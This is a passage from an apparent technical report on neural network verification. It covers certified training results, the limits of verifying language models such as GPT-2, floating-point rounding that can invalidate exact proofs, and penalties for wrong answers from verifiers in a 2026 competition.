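The traffic-sign networks are difficult for another reason: their activations jump between −1 and +1. No tool proved any of the 45 queries UNSAT. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and the other nine remain open. The listed methods of the three tools that scored on this set don't include the Boolean encodings from the section on binarized networks.

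### Training networks to be verifiable

Training can make a network easier to verify by keeping neurons stable and bounds tight. The 2019 networks by Kai Xiao and colleagues, described in the section on binarized networks, were an early example. Certified training goes further by including guaranteed bounds in the training objective, so the network learns to classify correctly even in the worst case the bounds allow.

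For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, which combines the loss on attacked images with a loss based on interval bounds. α,β-CROWN then ran on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
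| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The CIFAR-10 results are much better than those of Xiao and colleagues, whose larger network had a verified share of 41.4 per cent at ε = 2/255. Better training, different networks and a faster verifier all contributed.

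Training networks to be verifiable still makes them much less accurate. Ordinary training produces CIFAR-10 classifiers with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The network trained for ε = 2/255 is more than 10 percentage points below that, and the one for 8/255 misclassifies over 40 per cent of unaltered images. A likely reason is that tight bounds limit how sharply the output can change near each training image, which makes similar-looking classes harder to separate.

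Timeouts can also make it unclear which network is more robust. At ε = 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified share, but if every timed-out input proved robust, up to 74.61 per cent of its answers could be correct and robust, compared with 72.62 per cent for the other network. α,β-CROWN's results therefore do not show which is more robust. Across all six networks, the 2,994 timeouts used about 35 days of computing time. Kaulen argues that complete verification is becoming a bottleneck for research on certified training.

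He selected 60 of these queries for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

### The gap to language models

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters. This is fewer than VGG-16 has, but no verifier in these sources handles the whole model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) check one layer at a time because, they say, verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

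Ladner and Althoff study simpler networks trained to imitate parts of a language model and make its computations easier to interpret. They ask how far the imitation can differ from the original when synonyms replace words. Each word piece enters the model as a list of numbers, so they enclose the lists for all its synonyms in a convex region. They then construct a new region at each layer from the values that occur there, although ideally the verifier would propagate the first region through the entire model. Each resulting guarantee applies only to its layer's region and doesn't cover the path from the sentence to that layer.

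In GPT-2, the guaranteed limit on the difference grows in later layers. Attacks also find larger differences there, so loose bounds are not the only cause. Training one of the imitating networks with verification in mind reduced the limit by about 90 per cent.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guarantees for attention, the operation that combines information from different words, in the first two layers of GPT-2. The first-layer guarantees cover 480 queries from five samples. CROWN gave better results than intervals on small models but worse on GPT-2, so findings from small networks may not carry over to larger ones.

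The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only run the model and must cover every text up to a given length. In the worst case, it has to try all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 texts of ten pieces. A verifier that can use the model's weights may not have to try every text, but it still needs a compact description of the allowed texts, such as a set of logical constraints.

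The competition's text queries avoid most of these difficulties. In SafeNLP, a separate language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verified network is a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes those numbers as input. The proof does not cover the language model.

### When rounding changes the answer

An exact proof about a network's formulas can be wrong about the program that runs it. Single-precision numbers, a common format for neural networks, can't represent every whole number above 16,777,216. Take an input x between 0 and 1 and the network

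y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic, y = x. In single precision, the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216, so y is always 0. For the property that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.9, an exact verifier correctly answers UNSAT, but the running program violates the property for every such x. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such constants, but someone supplying a network could insert them deliberately.

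The result also depends on the order of the additions. If a program combines the two constants first, they cancel and y equals x again. Different programs and processors add long sums in different orders, so a borderline counterexample can be valid on one machine and not on another.

The competition's fixed version of ONNX Runtime makes its decisions reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the results in such borderline cases still depend on the software. A verifier can protect its own bounds from rounding error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when the tool runs on a CPU, but the leading tools get much of their speed from GPUs.

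### Wrong answers from complete verifiers

Unlike the 2025 version of SoundnessBench, the 2026 version includes queries that verifiers proved UNSAT as well as queries with hidden counterexamples. On its 60 queries, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 queries UNSAT and received one penalty, although its developers had proposed the set. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. PyRAT and CORA received none, but PyRAT found only seven counterexamples and CORA found none. They did not answer the other queries in time, which does not count as an error.

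SafeNLP led to further penalties, 86 for NeuralSAT and 54 for nnenum, another complete verifier. The published totals do not separate false UNSAT answers from invalid counterexamples, and only a false UNSAT answer would hide a real failure. Errors can also arise outside the search, as with Agate, a new tool that received 955 penalties after a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out.

The number of penalties is a minimum count of wrong answers, because some false UNSAT answers may go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 queries and received the full 100 points, while α,β-CROWN answered UNSAT on 123 and received 61.5. ACT's answers there may be correct, but it had received ten penalties elsewhere, and on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 queries UNSAT to α,β-CROWN's 127. The proposers of the transformer set had already removed queries for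 which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining ones may not reveal unsound verifiers.

For future editions, the organizers are considering using known answers where they exist. In the longer term, they want to require proofs of UNSAT answers.
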